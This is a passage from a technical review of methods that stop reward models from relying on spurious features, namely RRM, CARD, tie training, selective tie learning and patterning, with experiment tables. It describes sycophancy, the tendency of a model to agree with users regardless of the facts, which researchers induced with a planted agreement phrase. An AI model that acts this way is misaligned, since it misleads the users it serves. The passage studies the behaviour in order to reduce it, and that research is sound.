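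The experiment doesn't control for a preference inherited from pretraining. The shares also don't show whether choosing a response with the phrase meant accepting a worse answer, since the researchers inserted the phrase at random into good and bad responses.

Because strength is fixed at 1, the experiment cannot locate a switch point or show how RRM's advantage depends on the correlation. At a strength of 0.8 or 0.9, the original data would already contain counterexamples in which both responses belong to the prompt, so RRM might improve less on the ordinary model. A test at a prevalence of 0.1 also doesn't show what happens at 0.9, where using the phrase to choose between relevant responses would improve predictions for nine times as many original pairs.

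### Accuracy, length and the ODIN baseline

Liu and colleagues report that RRM raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2% when the models were trained on data without the planted phrase. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult chat prompts and from 78.5% to 83.9% on safety, but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and code. With a smaller model, Gemma-2-2b-it, the average rose by only 1.2 points, and reasoning accuracy again fell.

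They also trained language models by DPO on responses ranked by each reward model. The comparison included ODIN, which handles length with the two-output design that Zhang and colleagues used for bold text and lists. MT-Bench is another test of general chat ability, and the AlpacaEval 2 win rates below are adjusted for length.

| Reward model | MT-Bench score | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Average length in characters |
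|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.27 | 33.5% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 8.39 | 48.3% | 1,559 |
| RRM | 8.31 | 52.5% | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties | 8.44 | 51.7% | 1,722 |

ODIN produced the shortest responses, but it can be used only when length is already known to be the problem. RRM removed most of the extra length without requiring that knowledge. About 60% of preferred responses in the original data were longer than the rejected ones, and the augmented data were more evenly balanced.

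Leaving out the ties made little difference on the benchmarks, although by the arithmetic above they should account for most of the method's effect against a planted phrase. These results are consistent with that, because the benchmarks contain no planted phrase and measure many things at once. Liu and colleagues did not test the version without ties in the opening-phrase experiment, where the comparison would have been most informative.

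### Shortcuts that depend on the prompt

Shuffling cannot balance a feature that disappears when a response moves to another prompt, such as agreement with the user. If a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a response that agrees was usually written for that prompt, and a borrowed response about pancakes neither agrees nor disagrees. The extra pairs therefore contain almost no cases in which a response that agrees loses to a relevant, honest one.

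The method may even strengthen some shortcuts of this kind. The relevant response wins all eight mixed pairs, and if it repeats words from the question, it also overlaps more with the prompt than the borrowed response does. Overlap then predicts the winner almost perfectly in those pairs, so a model could learn to reward repetition as well as relevance.

Qualities that matter regardless of the prompt raise the opposite problem. Liu and colleagues point out that a safe and an unsafe response are labelled a tie when neither was written for the prompt, and that an unsafe rejected response can be labelled the winner when the other response is off topic. They propose filtering such pairs with a safety model, or having an AI system check the new labels against rules on safety, style and factual accuracy. Both remedies require some of the prior knowledge about which features matter that the shuffling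 was meant to make unnecessary.

### Separating the hidden variables

Ng and colleagues assume that hidden variables generate each prompt and response, and that the data include a surrogate, an observable stand-in for the shortcut such as response length or the presence of a keyword. Hidden variables that are statistically dependent on the surrogate count as spurious, and the largest set independent of it counts as non-spurious. A reward model that uses only the non-spurious set cannot respond to changes in the surrogate.

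In general, many different sets of hidden variables can explain the same texts equally well, so a network might find a set that mixes quality with the shortcut. Ng and colleagues prove that the non-spurious set is identifiable under certain assumptions. In plain words, these are:

- The hidden variables determine the text, and the text contains enough information to recover them all.
- The non-spurious variables have the same distribution whatever the value of the surrogate.
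- Any event that involves the spurious variables becomes more or less likely when the surrogate changes. Two values of the surrogate, such as "phrase present" and "phrase absent", can be enough.
- Every combination of hidden variables is possible at every value of the surrogate.

The proof is by contradiction. If a learned variable still depended on the spurious ones, its distribution would change with the surrogate, but training forces the two to be independent. The guarantee covers the information in the non-spurious variables as a group, so it does not separate correctness from politeness, for instance, or recover the original units of either.

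A further theorem removes the need for a surrogate by comparing raters. It assumes that each rater's reward is a linear function of some of the hidden variables, that every non-spurious variable affects all raters' rewards, and that no spurious variable affects all of them. Under these and some technical conditions, the variables that all raters share are the non-spurious ones. If every rater liked long answers, the method would classify length as non-spurious. Ng and colleagues did not test this version, since all their experiments use a surrogate.

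### Training the encoder and the reward model

CARD trains in two stages. The first uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses a text into a few numbers and a decoder reconstructs the text from them. The encoder starts from BERT and the decoder from GPT-2, two older pretrained language models. The encoder's output has a non-spurious part and a spurious part, and training minimises

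reconstruction error + β × distance from the prior + λ × dependence between the non-spurious part and the surrogate

The prior is the distribution that the hidden variables should follow at each value of the surrogate. Only its spurious part may change with the surrogate. With unlimited data and flexible enough networks, the first two terms would suffice, but Ng and colleagues found that the direct penalty on dependence helped when samples were limited. They set β to 0.1 and λ to 3.

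The second stage discards the spurious part and trains a small network on the rest with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. Only this stage uses preference labels, so training does not push the encoder to keep a feature merely because it predicts which response people prefer.

To check how well their method recovers hidden variables, Ng and colleagues generated artificial data in which those variables were known, with 20,000 samples for each of two surrogate values. They then predicted the true non-spurious variables from the learned ones, and vice versa. The average R², the share of variance that the predictions explained, was 0.83 over eight trials. Recovery was good but incomplete, and they attribute the shortfall to the limited sample and the difficulty of training the autoencoder. The check involves no preference pairs, so it tests the separation of the variables but not the reward model built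 on it.

### The agreement phrase

Ng and colleagues tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts. They used questions from TruthfulQA, a set designed to elicit common misconceptions. Each prompt contained a question and the user's tentative opinion, which was either correct or incorrect. The preferred response was correct and the rejected one was incorrect.

For prompts with a correct opinion, the researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response with probability 0.8. For prompts with an incorrect opinion, they added it to the rejected response with probability 0.2. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, half of all pairs have the phrase in only one response, and in 80% of those it is in the preferred response. In the test sets, the researchers lowered the first probability from 0.8 to 0.1 and raised the second from 0.2 to 0.9. This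 lowers strength from 0.8 to 0.1 but leaves prevalence at 0.5.

They compared CARD with random scores, an ordinary reward model trained on BERT embeddings, and CRM, Wang and colleagues' method, which adds a penalty to make the ordinary model less sensitive to the shortcut. They chose the best of five penalty weights for CRM in each experiment. In the sycophancy test, the best weight was 100, the largest they tried, so a stronger penalty might have done better.

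| Method | Lowest accuracy, agreement phrase | Lowest accuracy, review topic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| CRM | 54% | 34% |
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

For the agreement phrase, CARD's lowest accuracy across the test strengths was 16 points above the ordinary model's and nine above CRM's. CARD stayed within five points of a reward model trained without the phrase, while the ordinary model was sometimes more than 15 points away. These figures suggest that even the model trained without the phrase would have judged at most about 68% of pairs correctly at the hardest setting.

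The ordinary model's failure is unsurprising given such a weak core signal. Under the two-cue rule, a planted phrase with a strength of 0.8 outweighs a core cue that is right 68% of the time. If the model always followed the phrase in one-sided pairs and was right 68% of the time in the others, its accuracy at a test strength of 0.1 would be 39%. The measured 47% is between that and the 68% expected if it ignored the phrase, so the model seems to have relied heavily on the phrase without always following it.

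At every strength in the experiment, the phrase goes with the better response when the user is right and with the worse one when the user is wrong. A model that could judge whether the user is right could therefore use the phrase to identify the better response every time. The shortcut is to treat agreement as good without making that judgment. Because the phrase's relation to quality depends on the prompt, RRM would be only partly able to correct this kind of agreement, although it could still reduce a fixed preference for the words themselves.

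Training strength was 0.8 throughout, so the results do not show whether CARD's advantage grows, shrinks or disappears as the correlation approaches 1. A strength of 0.8 supplies 20 times as many counterexamples as 0.99 would at the same prevalence. Varying the strength of the test sets shows how much worse a fixed model performs when the correlation changes, but not what a model would have learned from different training data.

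### The topic of a review

In the other experiment, the task was to classify the sentiment of Amazon shoe reviews. The correct label was the preferred response and the incorrect label the rejected one. Ng and colleagues filtered the training reviews so that positive ones were about colour and negative ones about size. The share of reviews that followed this pattern ranged from 0% to 100% across test sets. The topic is part of the prompt, like the prompt type in the adversarial experiment, so a model that uses it must learn to prefer "positive" after a review about colour.

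CARD's lowest accuracy was 60%, compared with 31% for the ordinary model. Most of this gain remained when Ng and colleagues trained a reward model on both parts of the encoder's output.

| Input to the reward model | Lowest accuracy | Average bias towards the topic |
|---|---|---|
| Non-spurious part | 60% | 0.15 |
| Spurious part | 53% | 0.40 |
| Both parts | 55% | 0.42 |

Replacing BERT embeddings with the full set of hidden variables accounts for 24 of the 29 points, before the method discards anything. Compression may have removed information about both topic and sentiment, bringing the model closer to guessing. Random scores also beat the ordinary model on this measure, because guessing is better than following a reversed shortcut. The main evidence that separation works is that the bias measure fell from 0.42 to 0.15 when the reward model lost access to the spurious part.

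### The assumptions at a correlation of 1

CARD's definition of a non-spurious variable causes problems even when the correlation is far from perfect. If the surrogate records whether a response contains the phrase, and the phrase usually accompanies correct answers, then correctness also depends on the surrogate. The table shows the size of this dependence when each pair has one correct and one incorrect response.

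| Strength | Prevalence | Correct responses among those with the phrase | Correct responses among those without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 80% | 40% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 100% | 47% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 100% | 33% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 0% |

Correctness is independent of the phrase only at a strength of 0.5, and the theorem requires this independence of a non-spurious variable. At any other strength, correctness counts as spurious under the definition, and an encoder that achieved perfect independence would have to remove some of the information needed to rank responses. CARD could still succeed at 0.8 because the penalty is finite, so the encoder can keep some information about correctness if this helps it reconstruct the text.

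At a strength of 1, the requirement that every combination be possible also fails, because no incorrect response has the phrase. This is the loss of overlap that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe, but in the hidden variables. If prevalence is also 1, correctness and the phrase are the same variable in the training data, so complete independence from the phrase would leave no information about which response is correct. At a prevalence of 0.1, the dependence is weaker and CARD might keep most of its accuracy, although the proof does not apply.

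The topic experiment may have come close to the extreme case, because a strict filter would have made colour and positive sentiment always coincide. A reward model independent of the topic would then have predicted sentiment no better than chance. CARD's 60% therefore suggests that the filter left exceptions or that the encoder kept some information related to the topic. Training sets with different, known numbers of exceptions would distinguish these explanations.

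The encoder trains without preference labels, so a developer could train it on responses from outside the preference data, though Ng and colleagues did not try this. Adding the phrase to a random half of those responses would make the phrase independent of correctness. The reward model could then learn from pairs with a strength of 1, since the encoder would already have removed the phrase from its input. Deleting the words would be easier for a fixed phrase, but the same procedure could work for a tone or style that a language model can add at random and no simple rule can delete.

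## Choosing and weighting corrective pairs

Developers can also make up for missing counterexamples by adding ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in irrelevant features, and picking each winner at random. Moya and colleagues introduced this method, called tie training. *Selective Tie Learning* ranks candidate ties so that a developer needs fewer of them. Another approach, called patterning, changes how much each existing pair counts instead of adding pairs.

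### What a tie teaches

Suppose a good answer begins with "Sure, here is the response:". Deleting the phrase gives a second version of the same quality, so the two form a tie. A coin flip decides which one is labeled as preferred, and the pair is added to the training data with no change to the loss.

Let m be the margin, which here is the score of the version with the phrase minus the score of the version without it. Averaged over both outcomes of the coin flip, the loss is

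−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

The expected loss is lowest when the margin m is 0. Suppose m is 2. If the coin flip labels the response with the phrase as preferred, the model already ranks the pair correctly, and the gradient raises the margin with a magnitude of only 0.12. If the other response is labelled as preferred, the gradient lowers the margin with a magnitude of 0.88. On average, the margin and the phrase's weight both shrink.

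Ties do not push the core weights directly, because both versions have the same core features. In the linear theory of how irrelevant features gain weight, ties therefore add variance only in the irrelevant features. Moya and colleagues show that this reduces the irrelevant weights to at most the following fraction of their former size:

αλ₀/(αλ₀ + (1 − α)σ²)

Here α is the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, λ₀ is the variance of the irrelevant differences in ordinary pairs, and σ² is their variance in ties. If σ² is five times λ₀, the fraction is 64% when ties make up 10% of the data, 38% at 25% and 17% at 50%. The formula assumes small margins and irrelevant features that vary equally and independently. It matched the results of a linear experiment with 8,000 training pairs.

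Ties can still change the core weights indirectly. When core and irrelevant features are correlated, ordinary training gives both the wrong weights, because the irrelevant features account for part of the preference that the core features would otherwise explain. As ties shrink the irrelevant weights, the core weights move towards the values they would have if the model were trained on core features alone. In a linear experiment with a correlation of 0.5 between the two kinds of feature, ties moved the core weights about 80% of the way to those values.

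The two responses do not have to be exactly equal in quality, but if they differ slightly, the random labels also mildly penalize the core weights. Moya and colleagues tested ties whose core differences had a variance of 0.1, compared with 5 for the irrelevant differences. The irrelevant weights still fell sharply, and the core weights still moved in the right direction.

### Data without counterexamples

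When only one response in a tie contains the phrase, that response is labeled the loser half the time. Ties therefore count against the phrase even when the original data have no counterexamples. The two-cue example shows how many ties are needed. In the table, the core cue is right 75% of the time, the phrase has a strength of 1 and a prevalence of 0.5, and every tie has the phrase in only one response. The ideal weights are calculated, not measured.

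| Ties as a share of all pairs | Weight of the phrase | Weight of the core cue |
|---|---|---|
| None | No upper limit | 1.10 |
| 10% | 2.17 | 0.96 |
| 30% | 1.06 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.58 | 0.99 |

The core cue outweighs the phrase once ties make up about a third of the data, or one tie for every original pair in which only one response contains the phrase. The phrase's weight never reaches zero, because the original pairs keep increasing it.

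Moya and colleagues found the same benefit in their small reward-learning example, where ordinary comparisons determine only the sum of the weights on a useful feature and an irrelevant one. When ties made up a quarter of the data, the weight on the irrelevant feature moved towards zero.

A model trained on RRM's ties between off-topic responses can still learn to reward the phrase when a response fits the prompt. Ties made from good answers to the prompt discourage this, but they don't cover the phrase in bad answers, and at a strength of 1 no rejected response contains it. Making some ties from rejected responses would cover that case.

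### Ties in the hotel task

In the neural network experiment, Moya and colleagues made ties by keeping the core features and flipping the sign of the irrelevant ones. When ties made up 25% of the data, accuracy under a reversed correlation rose from about 25% to about 70%. Ties had little effect in small training sets, where the model had not yet learned much about quality.

For the language model, the researchers paired hotels of nearly equal value according to the formula that generated the labels. They gave one hotel, chosen at random, the most attractive irrelevant details, such as a new building and a large lobby, and the other the least attractive. They called these pairs informative ties. In uninformative ties, the irrelevant details followed quality as usual, so two nearly equal hotels also had similar details. Ties made up 30% of the training data in both cases, and the correlation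 in the ordinary pairs was 0.99.

| Added pairs | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.25% | 74.00% | 64.20% |
| Uninformative ties | 91.20% | 81.85% | 76.90% |
| One informative tie in ten | 90.75% | 84.10% | 81.70% |
| One informative tie in four | 89.40% | 83.40% | 83.20% |
| Informative ties only | 92.40% | 82.85% | 86.70% |

The training sets with informative and uninformative ties were the same size, so the amount of data cannot explain the difference in their results. Contrast in the irrelevant details added about 10 points on the reversed test. Uninformative ties still helped, which the researchers attribute to weak regularisation from the random labels.

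With informative ties, the model did better on the reversed test than on the test with the correlation removed, although any remaining reliance on the details would be expected to hurt most when they are reversed. The likely reason is that the details vary by degree. When they are reversed at a correlation of 0.99, two hotels of similar quality also have similar details, so a small remaining weight on the details rarely changes the hotels' order. If the details are random instead, they can differ greatly between two similar hotels, and the same small weight can decide the ranking. For graded features, a neutral test set can therefore be more sensitive than a reversed one once a debiasing method has removed most of the reliance.

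Moya and colleagues also varied the share of ties, using five random seeds at each level. Accuracy on the reversed test rose from 64.1% without ties to 75.5% when ties made up 10% of the data, and to 86.4% at 50%. With 5,000 ordinary pairs, these shares correspond to about 560 and 5,000 ties, so the first 560 or so produced about half of the gain.

### Choosing ties by their margin

If the model is indifferent between two tied responses (m = 0), the gradient has the same strength whichever response wins the coin flip, and the two directions cancel on average. The average gradient grows with the size of the margin and then levels off. In training, each tie usually gets only one label, so a tie at m = 0 uses computation and pushes the model in a random direction.

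*Selective Tie Learning* uses this to choose ties. A developer first trains a model on the ordinary pairs alone and uses it to score a pool of candidate ties. The developer then keeps the ties with the largest margins in either direction and trains a new model on the ordinary pairs plus those ties. Scoring needs only forward passes, which evaluate text without computing gradients.

A tie's usefulness depends on more than its margin, because responses differ in many irrelevant features at once and training on a tie can lower one irrelevant weight while raising another. The paper therefore also derives each tie's influence, an estimate of how much the tie would reduce the irrelevant part of the model's margins on ordinary pairs. Influence depends on the margin, the tie's mix of irrelevant differences, and how strongly the ordinary pairs constrain each weight.

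If the irrelevant differences in ties follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of variances and correlations as in ordinary pairs, the expected influence of a tie is proportional to

m × tanh(m/2)

By this formula, a tie with a margin of 2 should reduce reliance 3.3 times as much as one with a margin of 1. Ranking ties by margin is then the best rule when only the margins are known.

The researchers tested these predictions in a linear model with 1,000 ordinary pairs and 500 ties. They added each tie on its own, retrained the model and compared the result with the tie's predicted influence. The predictions had a relative error of 4.2% and the right sign in 99.8% of cases. When they added ties in groups, 100 ties chosen by margin raised reversed accuracy as much as about 300 random ones. In a neural network that received a scrambled mixture of the features, 500 ties chosen by margin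 did better than 1,500 random ones.

### Hotels and emojis

The language model experiments used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, trained by DPO on 5,000 ordinary pairs, with a pool of 2,000 candidate ties and three random seeds.

In the hotel task, the model had to prefer the better of two hotel profiles. With probability 0.85, all seven irrelevant details matched the hotel's quality. Otherwise, each detail took a random value. In the reversed test set, better hotels had worse details. To make a tie, the researchers took the preferred hotel and replaced its seven details with those of a randomly chosen profile.

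The emoji task used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of responses with safety labels. Every pair had one safe and one unsafe response, and the safe one was always preferred. The researchers added zero to eight small blue diamonds to each response, never the same number to both. The safe response received more diamonds with probability 0.95, and a coin flip decided the remaining cases. The correlation's strength was therefore 0.975, leaving about 125 counterexamples in 5,000 pairs. In the reversed test set, the safe response received fewer diamonds in all but the coin-flip cases. Each tie consisted of a safe response and a copy of it without diamonds.

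| Added ties | Hotels, reversed accuracy | Emojis, reversed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | About 46% |
| 500 at random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| 500 with the largest margins | 92.1% | 68.4% |
| All 2,000 | 95.3% | 75.5% |

The 46% figure is calculated from two other results. Without ties, the model scored 96.1% on matched emoji pairs and 71.1% on neutral ones. Neutral accuracy should be the average of matched and reversed accuracy in this task, which implies 46.1% on reversed pairs. With all 2,000 ties, the same calculation gives 75.4%, close to the measured 75.5%.

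On hotels, selection achieved nearly the full benefit of the pool with a quarter of the ties. On emojis, it achieved about three quarters of the benefit. Neutral accuracy also rose, so the selected ties did not simply make the model prefer worse details or fewer diamonds. With 500 selected ties, neutral accuracy was 92.9% on hotels and 81.3% on emojis, compared with 85.7% and 77.5% for random ties. Ranking by influence requires gradients and an estimate of the loss's curvature, but it worked only about as well as ranking by margin on hotels and less well on emojis.

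The model still relied somewhat on diamonds even with the full pool, scoring 92.6% on matched pairs and 75.5% on reversed ones. Yet it gave a safe response almost the same score with and without diamonds, and the average squared margin on such pairs had fallen from 20.69 to 0.70. Even small margins can decide close comparisons, but the choice of ties may also have contributed. Every tie came from a safe response, while in the reversed test the unsafe response usually has more diamonds. The model could have learned to ignore diamonds in safe responses without fully learning to ignore them in unsafe ones. Adding and removing diamonds in unsafe responses would test this.

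A repeat of both tasks with Qwen3-4B, a larger model, used one seed. Accuracy on reversed hotel pairs was 12.7% without ties, 27.2% with 500 random ties, and 62.6% with 500 ties selected by margin. On emojis, accuracy was 63.4% with random ties and 71.1% with selected ties. The hotel results were erratic, with accuracy falling from 55.7% with 300 selected ties to 46.0% with 400.

When there were many ties, continuing to train the existing model worked less well than starting again. With the full pool, continued training reached 80.2% on reversed hotel pairs, while fresh training reached 95.3%. With only 100 selected ties, continued training did better, at 67.3% against 55.9%. Despite these gains, the model may still have been using the details, since its average squared margin on tied hotels was higher after continued training than before it at every number of ties tested.

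### Correlations that stayed fixed

Neither tie paper varies the training correlation in its language model experiments. The synthetic data in *Selective Tie Learning* have two correlation parameters. The first, a, sets how closely the irrelevant features track quality, and the second, t, sets how closely the noise in those features tracks the noise in the core features. Varying a and t independently could separate the theory's two sources of reliance, but the paper sets both to 1 in training, 0 in the neutral test and −1 in the reversed test. In the linear model, adding all 500 ties lowered matched accuracy from 86.0% to 84.2% and raised neutral accuracy from 71.0% to 81.1%.

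The two hotel tasks differ in more than the strength of the correlation, so comparing them does not replace a sweep over correlation strengths. Without ties, reversed accuracy was 64.2% at a correlation of 0.99 in the earlier experiment but 30.5% at 0.85 in the later one. The later task adds to each hotel's quality a random amount that the profile does not mention, and the irrelevant details track the total. They therefore help predict a part of quality that price, distance and star rating cannot, which gives the model more reason to rely on them. The earlier model also chose between two hotels in a prompt, while the later one compared complete profiles as separate responses.

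### Ties that only look equal

Both papers made their ties with procedures known to keep quality equal or nearly equal. Deleting diamonds does not make a response less safe, and the hotel formulas do not include lobby size. With natural responses, someone has to judge whether two are equally good, and raters may call them tied only because both look good.

A tie between two responses that match in appearance would not reduce a model's reliance on appearance. If one response is actually better, the random label also lowers the model's weight on quality, as in a near-tie with a large core difference. A set of ties chosen by appearance could therefore make the original problem worse.

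The researchers accept that ties cannot improve a model beyond the best judgement its developers can obtain, but argue that ties based on careful judgement can still reduce its reliance on what looks good at a glance and on any other irrelevant features that differ between the tied responses. They also consider ties safer than asking raters which of two nearly equal responses is slightly better, because irrelevant features are especially likely to sway close decisions.

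Selecting by margin could add to the difficulty. If a pool contains false ties, in which one response is actually better, a model that has learned something about quality will give some of them large margins, so the rule would favour pairs that a developer should remove. The experiments avoid this because their pools contain no false ties, but a developer using human judgements would need to check the selected pairs again.

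### Reweighting the existing pairs

Patterning doesn't require writing new responses or judging whether they are equal. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used it in *Patterning in Practice* to reduce a reward model's preference for long and heavily formatted responses. They trained Gemma 2 9B Instruct on a version of the Skywork preference data, calculated a new weight for each pair, and retrained the model.

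The weights come from susceptibilities. A susceptibility measures how a property of the trained model would respond if one training pair counted for more. The calculation works as follows:

1. Starting from the trained reward model, a sampling procedure produces many slightly different versions that still fit the training data well.
2. For each version, the researchers record its loss on every training pair and on several sets of test pairs.
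3. If versions with a lower loss on a training pair also tend to have a lower loss on a test set, giving that pair more weight should improve performance on the test set. The susceptibility is the negative covariance between the test loss and the pair's loss, measured relative to the average training loss.
4. The researchers specify the changes they want in the test losses, and a matrix calculation converts them into one weight per training pair.

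A susceptibility, like influence in *Selective Tie Learning*, describes the effect of a small change, so the researchers have to retrain the model to find out whether a large reweighting works.

The test sets came from RM-Bench, which presents each answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. On Easy pairs, the correct answer has the longer or more formatted style. On Normal pairs, the styles match. On Hard pairs, the incorrect answer has the longer or more formatted style, so these pairs serve as a reversed test set. One version of the method used a target for each difficulty level, aiming for lower performance on Easy pairs and higher performance on Hard ones. Another used 15 targets, one for each level in each of five kinds of task.

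| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Three targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Fifteen targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

With three targets, the gap between Easy and Hard pairs shrank from 45 points to 17. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard pairs and fell by 14.0 on Easy ones, while Normal accuracy changed little. A model that relied less on style but was no better at judging content would be expected to show this pattern. Wang and colleagues compare the gain with that of SteerRM, a debiasing method that needs no retraining and whose best reported gain is 13.2 points, though on a different reward model.

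The researchers used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to measure the main result, so RewardBench 2 is the more independent check. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points with three targets and by 4.3 with fifteen. The three-target version also did much worse on safety prompts that a model should answer instead of refusing. The researchers traced most of this loss to a small class of training pairs and confirmed the cause with an ablation. Weights calculated for the 9B model also reduced style bias in Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters and, to a lesser extent, in Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that the weights reflect properties of the data as well as of the 9B model.

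### Reweighting as counterexamples disappear

The Skywork data contain many counterexamples, and the strength of the correlation for lists is only 0.655 in Bharadwaj and colleagues' sample, so patterning has not been tested on a correlation close to 1.

Suppose 5,000 pairs have a planted phrase in only one response, and a share s of these pairs support the correlation. A developer can remove the correlation by giving each counterexample a weight of s/(1 − s) and each supporting pair a weight of 1. The last column shows how many equally weighted pairs would give about the same precision.

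| Strength | Counterexamples | Weight of each | Effective number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.655 | 1,725 | 1.9 | 4,520 |
| 0.9 | 500 | 9 | 1,800 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 99 | 198 |
| 1 | 0 | – | – |

At 0.99, reweighting can still balance the phrase, but the result depends heavily on 50 pairs. If a few of them have wrong labels, or if they happen to share another feature, the model will learn those errors or that feature too.

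At a strength of 1, no set of positive weights can lower the correlation, because whenever only one response in a pair contains the phrase, that response is the preferred one. Giving those pairs less weight slows the growth of the reward model's weight on the phrase in a short training run. Giving them zero weight is the same as deleting them, which removes a tenth of the data if the prevalence is 0.1 and all of it if the prevalence is 1. Tie training keeps the original pairs, so the model can still learn about quality from them while the ties train it not to reward the phrase.
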